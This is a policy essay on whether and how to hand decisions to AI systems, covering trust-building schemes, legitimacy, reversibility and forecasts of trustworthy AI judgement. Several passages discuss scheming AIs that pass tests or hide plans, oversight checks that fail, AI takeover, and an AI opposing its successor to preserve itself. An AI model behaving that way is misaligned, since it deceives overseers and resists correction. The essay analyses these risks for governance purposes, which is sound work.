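Handing decisions over to AI is worthwhile if it is safer than keeping people in charge, even if it isn't perfectly safe. People leak secrets, make mistakes and take bribes. An AI system that replaces human supervisors therefore has to be at least as skilled and well behaved as they are.

Testers can check skill with trial projects, as employers do. Good behaviour after the handover is harder to establish, but developers could use four kinds of evidence:

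- The AIs aren't faking good behaviour, and they have behaved well on similar work.
- Automatic checks would stop the AIs even if they wanted to misbehave, for example because several of them would have to conspire without any of them raising the alarm.
- AIs working under human supervision have already studied the handover so thoroughly that more human research would hardly change the conclusion.
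- The AIs have incentives to behave well, such as rewards for reporting each other.

Automatic checks will probably fail once the AIs become capable enough, so they are only a temporary safeguard. Incentives are even weaker, because an AI that expects to take over has little use for a reward. That leaves the first kind of evidence as the main basis for trusting AIs.

Nobody can test an AI on decades of work before relying on it to do decades of work. One proposal is to extend trust in small steps. People first check that an AI can be trusted with three months of work. That AI then helps build and check one that can be trusted with six months, and so on. Seven doublings would reach 32 years, and no generation would have to judge a successor very different from itself.

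Critics of this plan doubt the first step. If people can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones, they may train the first AI to share their mistakes, which it may then pass on. Supporters reply that people can check whether the AI changes its mind in response to new evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable people do, without having to grade its conclusions. This is a good test for ordinary bias, but a scheming AI could pass it. And if developers catch the first AI scheming, training it to stop may only teach it to hide its plans better.

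### Is there enough time to keep people in charge?

The case for an early handover depends on how much work must be done in the time available. Suppose a responsible company is three months ahead of a reckless rival, and dealing with the danger requires as much research and strategy work as its 1,000 human researchers would do in 25 to 125 years. To finish within those three months, the company would have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as its researchers do.

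AI systems might think 50 times as fast as people. Using 100,000 AI researchers instead of 1,000 human ones might speed up the work by another factor of 10 to 20, and working around the clock might speed it up by a further factor of three. Together, these would make the work 1,500 to 3,000 times as fast. Even at the lower speed, 25 years of work would take about six days and 125 years would take a month, which would leave at least two months for training and testing.

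If people had to check and understand everything, the AIs might speed up the work only tenfold. In three months, the company would do two and a half years of work, a tenth of the lower estimate.

These numbers are based on the assumption that AI with roughly human judgement on strategy and other conceptual questions is good enough. AI with noticeably worse judgement would only go wrong faster. The company could train a more capable model, but this would use up some of the three months and increase the risk of scheming. With less time left, the company might then need an even more capable model.

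Whether a handover is worth the risk also depends on the alternative. Suppose that keeping people in charge prevents scheming AIs from doing any harm, but leaves a 40% chance of disaster from the rival. If the company hands over, the AIs cut the rival's risk to 5% unless they are scheming, in which case disaster is certain. The total risk is then

s + (1 − s) × 5%

where s is the chance that they are scheming. Handing over is safer if s is below about 37%. Now suppose an agreement with the rival gives the company several more years, so that the risk with people in charge falls to 10%. Handing over is then safer only if s is below about 5%. A government that can arrange such an agreement should demand much better evidence before it lets a company hand over.

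The calculation also assumes that only the rival can change. The rival might suffer a setback, or governments might intervene, but neither would help after the company had handed decisions over to scheming AIs. And it assumes the leading company behaves responsibly. Greenblatt fears that a company might ignore an AI's advice to slow down. It might even train its AI to stop giving unwelcome advice, such as a warning that the company is being reckless.

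### The case for morally reflective AI

Greenblatt's AIs would leave the largest questions of value to people. In a June 2026 essay, Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should eventually hand over those questions too, along with most other high-stakes decisions. AIs could become more virtuous than people, because developers can aim for virtue, which evolution did not do. They could also become far more intelligent, and quick enough to handle dangers that develop faster than people can make decisions.

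Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI advice alone isn't enough, because people often ignore moral arguments they find strange or inconvenient. Most past societies committed terrible wrongs without recognising them, and ours probably does too. An AI might conclude that people should care much more about the suffering of wild animals, or of conscious digital minds if these ever exist, and most people might ignore it.

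The essay sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions:

1. There is strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, such as good behaviour when they had important opportunities to misbehave.
2. They are good at philosophy, want to find moral truths and will sometimes hold unpopular views.
3. They remain willing to change their values, and don't want to fix their current ones permanently.
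4. Their preferences are coherent and change only for good reasons, which isn't true of current AI.
5. They are intelligent enough for the decisions they get. For most decisions to pass to them, they should be immensely more intelligent than people.
6. They have done well with less important decisions, such as running a company, and then advised people on important ones for some time.

The fifth condition conflicts with Greenblatt's advice to start with AIs barely capable enough for the job. The two could be combined if the weaker AIs first helped people decide whether to trust stronger ones. The second condition is harder to satisfy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better than the best humans, but philosophers can't easily recognise a correct moral view that they all reject. Running a company well is also weak evidence of wisdom about animals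 or future generations, because a company's accounts don't include them.

Letting people veto an AI's decisions can be worthwhile even if they are worse judges than the AI and most of their vetoes are mistakes. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 major decisions, of which 10 would be disastrous. People veto 8 of those 10, but also 198 of the 990 good ones. Only 4% of their vetoes are right, but the veto is still worthwhile if a disaster does more than about 25 times as much harm as losing a good decision. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. That comparison leaves out disasters such as wars, because a chess game can't end in anything worse than a loss.

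### Would AI rule be legitimate?

Knowing best does not by itself give someone the right to rule. *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) argues that governments' growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions. The argument builds on work by the philosopher David Estlund, who calls inferring authority from superior knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, a surgeon may know better than a patient whether to operate, but still needs the patient's consent.

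Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand power to representatives, and that nobody thinks the public must vote on which cancer treatments to develop. On some plausible views, the quality of the decisions matters most. If conscious digital minds come to outnumber people, denying them political rights would exclude nearly everyone the decisions affect, but granting those rights would hand most decisions to AI.

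The comparison with representatives overlooks that voters can vote out a representative without understanding economics, but might have no way to remove an AI government. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) objects that handing decisions to AI would take away citizens' equal share of control, and that citizens couldn't give informed consent to a process they don't understand.

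Central banks and courts are a closer comparison, since voters don't elect most of the people who run them. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this kind of delegation works because those who delegate can monitor the institution, judge its performance and take back its powers. But a superintelligence would understand the government far better than the government understood it.

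Rost tests rule by a superintelligence with limited powers against six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct the AI, freedom from domination, limited scope and resilience. It fails four of them for structural reasons. Better institutions might fix the failures of scope and resilience. The other two are harder to fix, because citizens couldn't follow the AI's reasons or effectively contest its decisions. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. On this view, a perfectly kind superintelligence would still dominate the people it ruled.

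These objections are much weaker against AIs that are only about as capable as human experts. If the AIs worked slowly enough, citizens could follow their reasoning or hire people who could.

In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) thinks that the most popular objections to rule by the competent don't apply to AI, but that AI rule is still wrong because it would give peoples too little opportunity for moral achievement. A nation that abolishes slavery after a long campaign has achieved something it couldn't claim if an AI had done it. Missing out on that achievement is a real loss, but an enslaved person would surely have preferred an AI to abolish slavery fifty years earlier.

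### Who answers for a mistake?

Handing decisions over to AI could also leave nobody responsible for them. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to a Vatican meeting on AI on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV (2026) said that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, so that people who are harmed would confront a faceless entity. He added that some decisions must never be delegated. Decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, he said, need "effective, informed and responsible human oversight" (English text reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *Report from the Vatican*).

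One reply is that the people who hand over a decision can stay responsible for it. A law could name a minister who must answer for an AI's actions and compensate anyone it harms. This would stop the minister from using the AI as an excuse, but it wouldn't ensure that the people overseeing the AI understood what they were approving. The supervisor with 10,000 tasks a day would still fail the Pope's test, even if the law made clear who was to blame.

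Another reply is that some emergencies leave no time for oversight. People can partly solve this problem by approving actions in advance. Automatic systems can shut down a nuclear reactor without asking anyone, because people have already agreed when a shutdown is right. A government could similarly approve particular emergency actions for an AI, but not for dangers that nobody has imagined.

### Can people take the decisions back?

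People can hand power to AIs later if they keep it now, but once AIs hold it, people may get it back only if the AIs agree. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't think this makes human control clearly safer, since people have kept harmful institutions in place for centuries and may do something irreversible while they wait. The essay still recommends that an early handover include a legal process for people to take back control.

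In a critique posted by a reader of Forethought's newsletter, an AI objected that no legal mechanism could force vastly more intelligent AIs to give up power once they controlled the infrastructure. This seems right if the AIs are unwilling. But a legal process could still be useful with AIs that want to obey it, because it would establish whose request they should accept.

In a podcast, Forethought also discusses the opposite idea, that we could "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. If people could cancel a handover whenever they disliked a decision, they might do so just when the AI was correcting a serious moral error. But they would also want to cancel it if the AI was wrong, and on the hardest moral questions they couldn't tell which was the case. Odysseus knew before he sailed that the Sirens were dangerous, and people who bound themselves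 to an AI would have to be just as sure that its judgement was sound.

Taking decisions back also requires people who can still make them. Officials could lose this ability, like the doctors who found fewer growths after getting used to AI, and the AIs' success would hide the loss. To stay in practice, officials would need to make some plans themselves and carry them out, as well as review the AIs' plans.

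### Who controls the AIs?

Whoever secretly controlled the AIs would control every institution that had handed over its decisions. Another reader of Forethought's newsletter warned that giving digital minds political rights could make this easier, since a company could create millions of them to vote in its interests. Bentham's Bulldog replied that AIs under a company's influence wouldn't be virtuous, so they wouldn't meet the conditions for a handover. The reader answered that a company could make its AIs virtuous to encourage the handover, then change them afterwards. This is a strong objection, because the six conditions concern what the AIs are like at the time of the handover. Checks on changes to the models, like those in the previous section, would have to continue for as long as the AIs held power.

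Bentham's Bulldog also suggests having several countries build the AIs together, or requiring the leading companies' AIs to agree before a plan goes ahead. If three AIs each had an independent 10% chance of being under someone's secret control, the chance of all three being controlled would be 0.1%. But if there were a 5% chance that one government could force all three companies to cooperate, the risk would be at least 5%, and adding more companies from the same country might not reduce it.

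### Handing over a little at a time

Governments can hand some decisions over to AI and keep others. Greenblatt describes partial deference, in which people keep doing whatever the AIs do badly. For example, people might choose the strategy while AIs do the safety research, until later AIs can be trusted with both. People and AIs could also work on the same problem in parallel and compare results. This works best when any failure would be obvious and harmless.

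Bentham's Bulldog proposes that people control the solar system and AIs decide how to use the rest of the universe. Most people care little about distant galaxies, so they might accept this, and the AIs' moral views could still guide most of what happens in the future. But this would not settle who should decide about dangerous technology on Earth now.

A government could divide decisions by how easily it can undo them. It could let an AI pause the training of a new model but not approve it, because a mistaken approval might be impossible to reverse, while a mistaken pause would waste money and delay the project by a few weeks. The government would also need to limit how long a pause could last without a minister's consent. Otherwise, the AI could in effect cancel the project by continuing to pause it.

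People must also be able to end the arrangement. Rost argues that the power to override or dissolve it must rest with identifiable human institutions, and that they must be capable of using it. A law that let parliament remove an AI for bad strategy would fail this test if parliament couldn't tell good strategy from bad. It would be better for the AI's authority to expire every year unless parliament voted to renew it. Members who had doubts could then vote against renewal without proving that the AI had made a mistake.

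## Forecasts of when AI judgement will deserve trust

A parliament that had to renew an AI's authority every year would want to know how soon an AI could deserve any. At least four things have to happen first, and they may happen years apart:

1. AI matches the best human judges on questions that events settle.
2. It matches them on questions that are hard to check.
3. Testers can verify that it reports what it believes.
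4. Outsiders can confirm what the testers found.

Forecasters have published estimates of when AI will match superforecasters and when it will reach expert level in most fields. A government has much less information about when AI will be honest and when outside confirmation will be possible.

### Matching the best forecasters

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute projected that AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The projection assumed that the best models' Brier scores would keep improving by about 0.016 a year. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later gave the same month and a slightly narrower interval.

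Individual predictions varied much more. The statistician Nate Silver expected parity in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen in one or two. According to Good Judgment, in a survey that the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

Extrapolating with a straight line worked well. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters, four months ahead of the projection. On ForecastBench's dataset questions, the projected date was June, and AI caught up in May. The survey's respondents may still be right, because they were predicting when AI would beat superforecasters, and the July scores fit a tie better than a win.

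The method was also lucky. GPT-4.5, the leading model when the institute drew its line, had been copying the market prices that came with many of its questions. The same method would have failed badly on Metaculus's tournaments. Wilson gives the professionals' lead over the best bots as 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, followed by 8.9, 17.7 and 20.03. Anyone who extended that trend in mid-2025 would have expected the lead to keep growing, but it had almost disappeared by spring 2026.

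Even true parity on these tests wouldn't show that AI can do everything a minister wants from a forecaster. The tests mostly cover whether something will happen, such as whether a ceasefire will hold, but a minister also wants to know whether it will hold *if* the government sends peacekeepers. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions and expected it to improve gradually.

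A correct answer to a conditional question can also mislead. If governments send peacekeepers mainly to the shakiest ceasefires, ceasefires with peacekeepers may collapse more often, even if the peacekeepers help. To study whether AI can tell causation from correlation, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position after changing one decision.

### Matching experts on questions that are hard to check

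The forecasts closest to this question are about when AI will match human experts at nearly everything. Nobody has a measure of AI's performance on twenty-year strategies that they could extrapolate.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In April and May 2026, it asked about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These figures imply an overall chance of about 20% by 2039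 (0.8 × 0.25).

AI could meet this definition and still be a poor adviser, because the tenth of a diplomat's tasks it fails at might be the ones that require judgement. It could also become a good adviser before it meets the definition, if it judged well but cost too much to meet it.

Others expect expert-level AI much sooner. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said "at least the better part of a decade". The new date depends on AI first matching the best AI researchers, then making years of progress in a single year.

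Two weeks later, Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They disagreed mainly about whether AI could greatly speed up its own improvement without more chips or data. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that this would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

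Patel's and Erdil's dates are ten years apart partly because they refer to different milestones, and automating all work is harder than matching experts' knowledge. Both dates are personal judgements, but Kokotajlo's group has published more formal forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They assume nobody deliberately slows progress much.

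### How earlier forecasts have fared

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, but reading their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have given quite accurate forecasts.

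The errors were largest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. AI solved one in September 2026, although in early summer top forecasters had given only a 5% chance of that happening that year, according to Alexander.

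AI also improved at programming faster than experts expected. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

Not every group was too slow about everything. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress:

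| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard maths test | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on a test of fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on a cybersecurity test | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

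These forecasters overestimated how much the public would worry. That is only one question, but it is a reason not to treat all forecasts alike. A government should probably assume that AI will gain abilities earlier than the experts forecast, but it has much less reason to expect laws, audits and public confidence to arrive early.

Forecasters also shouldn't overcorrect their predictions of AI ability. Many of the recent underestimates have the same cause, a faster trend that began in 2024, so they are closer to one mistake than to dozens of independent ones. If that trend slows, forecasters who have learned to expect faster progress will overestimate it.

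A minister also can't solve the problem of forecasting AI progress by asking an AI. Alexander notes that AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated that progress, so their good general record should carry less weight on this subject.

### Dates for honesty and outside confirmation

None of these forecasters gives a date by which anyone could verify an AI's honesty, but some say AI should not become more capable until someone can. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano would pause progress on the most advanced systems until alignment and security are ready. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that time matters even if AI does most of the alignment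 research.

It is harder to predict when models will be honest enough to trust, because honesty has no obvious threshold like the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Researchers can track how often models lie in tests, but a scheming model could never lie in a test and still deceive people elsewhere.

Forecasters could still predict narrower results, such as whether independent auditors will be able to tell 20 secretly sabotaged models from 20 sound ones by the end of 2028, with at most two mistakes. They could also predict whether two rival states will publish matching results from their own tests of the same model. Detecting planted sabotage wouldn't prove that auditors could detect aims that nobody had planted. But if a panel like LEAP answered such questions alongside its usual ones, governments could see whether experts expect verification to lag behind AI ability, and by how many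 years.

Outsiders can already confirm some things, such as how fast an AI company is progressing. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Pace is easier to measure than honesty, since a company has less opportunity to fake its pace when evaluators can watch its researchers work.

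### Dangerous abilities may come first

Forethought worries that AI will learn to build technology before it can judge whether doing so is wise, and this worry looks stronger now than it did in 2024. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Patel argues that AI research offers similar feedback, because a researcher can change the training recipe, run it, and measure whether the model has improved. Anthropic estimates that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

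The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without this ability, and that AI companies need better results more than new theories. If both are right, AI could build its own successor while still being poor at asking questions such as whether to build it.

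Faster thinking speeds up judgement more than it speeds up drug development, because an AI can work through an argument about strategy without waiting for an experiment, while a drug trial still takes years. Kokotajlo also expects current weaknesses, such as learning inefficiently from data, to disappear fairly quickly once AI automates AI research. But a government would then get good advice only after the intelligence explosion had begun, and it would have needed that advice earlier.

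The explosion would also leave little time to check the advice. Erdil describes the scenario as perhaps ten years of progress in six months. At that rate, even if good judgement were only two years of research behind, it would arrive about five weeks later. A parliament could hardly organise an audit in five weeks, and by the time the audit finished, a newer model would have replaced the one tested.

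### Could AI itself advise slowing down?

Wei Dai hopes useful strategic advice might come earlier. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), Dai suggests that AIs with good strategic judgement might realise that letting AI improve itself is too dangerous, because they themselves aren't good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy. They could then persuade people to pause and help them arrange it. Dai had previously concentrated on making AI better at philosophy, but strategy may be easier to teach because the goal is clearer and AI can build on simpler kinds of strategy.

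An AI that doesn't know how to make a successor safe can still notice that nobody else does. A reader of Dai's post imagines a model replying that the leading experts disagree dramatically about alignment, so people should slow down unless they want to take a big risk. This advice seems sensible, but it mostly repeats what human experts think, which ministers can already find out.

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber explains how AI advice could achieve more than human warnings have. If people everywhere had trustworthy advisers whose reasoning others could check, they might learn that an intelligence explosion was dangerous and that everyone else had learned it too. Governments could also find agreements that benefit all of them. Goldhaber stresses that developers mustn't build the conclusion into the advisers, because nobody would then have reason to trust it.

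#### When advice is enough

One objection is that many people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but can't coordinate the world to stop it. Whether AI advice would help depends on what rival states want. Suppose two states each value the outcomes like this:

| | The other state pauses | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| We pause | 10 | 0 |
| We race | 6 | 4 |

If p is the chance that the other state pauses, pausing is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 6p + 4(1 − p). Pausing is better when p is above 50%. In this case, advisers that both states trust could get them both to pause just by convincing each that the other sees the danger too.

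Suppose that racing while the other state pauses is worth 12 instead of 6, because the winner expects to dominate the world. Racing is then better whatever the other state does, so reassurance is useless and the states would need inspections and penalties. But 12 may be too high if the winner would probably lose control of its own AI. An adviser that convinced both states of this could bring the value back to 6, which would do more good than reassurance.

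#### Reasons the advice may fail

Developers may train their models not to warn against training a successor. Several readers of Dai's post raise versions of this concern, and Goldhaber notes that AI companies have a strong incentive to play down catastrophic risks. A warning from a company's own model would therefore be stronger evidence than approval from the same model.

An AI that cared about its own future could still have a selfish reason to oppose its successor, because the new model would replace it. It might also support a successor that was safe for the old model but not for people. Dai accepts that the plan could backfire if the AIs aren't aligned, because being better at strategy would help them take over.

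Finally, the advice may come too late. Goldhaber fears that building trustworthy advisers could take much longer than building smarter ones. AI may also pass quickly through the stage where it is wise enough to recommend a pause but too weak to ignore people who disagree.

These objections matter less when the advice is to pause, because a pause is easier to undo. A government could reasonably delay a training run for a month to check a warning from an AI it only half trusts.

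### Multiplying the chances

The following example shows how to calculate the probability that all four conditions will hold by the end of 2030, but two of its numbers are purely illustrative.

| Condition | Chance by 2030 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best judges on questions that events settle | 95% | Near-parity in 2026, with some doubt about conditional questions |
| AI matches them on questions that are hard to check | 40% | Between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's chances of AI beyond any human expert before 2029 |
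| Testers can verify its honesty | 30% | Illustrative |
| Outsiders can confirm this | 40% | Illustrative |

The LEAP experts' forecasts imply a much lower figure than 40% for hard questions, and Patel's a higher one. If the conditions are independent, the chance of all four is

0.95 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.40 ≈ 4.6%

The four conditions in the table probably aren't independent. Governments and companies that take safety seriously might fund better advisers, honesty tests and audits at the same time. For example, the last three conditions might have chances of 60%, 50% and 70% in a careful future, and 20%, 10% and 10% in a careless one. If the two futures are equally likely, each condition is as likely overall as before, but the chance of all four rises to about 10%.

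The ordering problem suggests the opposite pattern. In a fast future, AI might have a 70% chance of matching experts on hard questions, but there would be so little time for other work that verified honesty might have only a 10% chance and outside confirmation 20%. In an equally likely slow future, the three chances might be 10%, 50% and 60%. The overall chance of each condition is again unchanged, but the chance of meeting all four falls to about 2%.

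| How the conditions are related | Chance of all four | Chance of the other three if AI matches experts on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress leaves no time for verification | 2% | 5% |
| Independent | 5% | 11% |
| Tend to succeed or fail together | 10% | 25% |
| Overlap as much as possible | 30% | 75% |

The right-hand column is more useful to a government, which will have to decide whether to trust AI's judgement only if AI can match experts on hard questions. The column also shows why faster progress is a poor way to get trustworthy advice. Suppose the four conditions are independent and accepting Patel's view raises the estimated chance of matching experts from 40% to 80%. The chance of meeting all four conditions doubles to about 9%, but the chance of capable AI without good grounds to trust it also doubles, from 35% to 71%. Raising the chance of verifying honesty from 30%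 to 60% instead would also bring the chance of meeting all four to about 9%, while cutting the chance of capable AI without good grounds to trust it to 31%.
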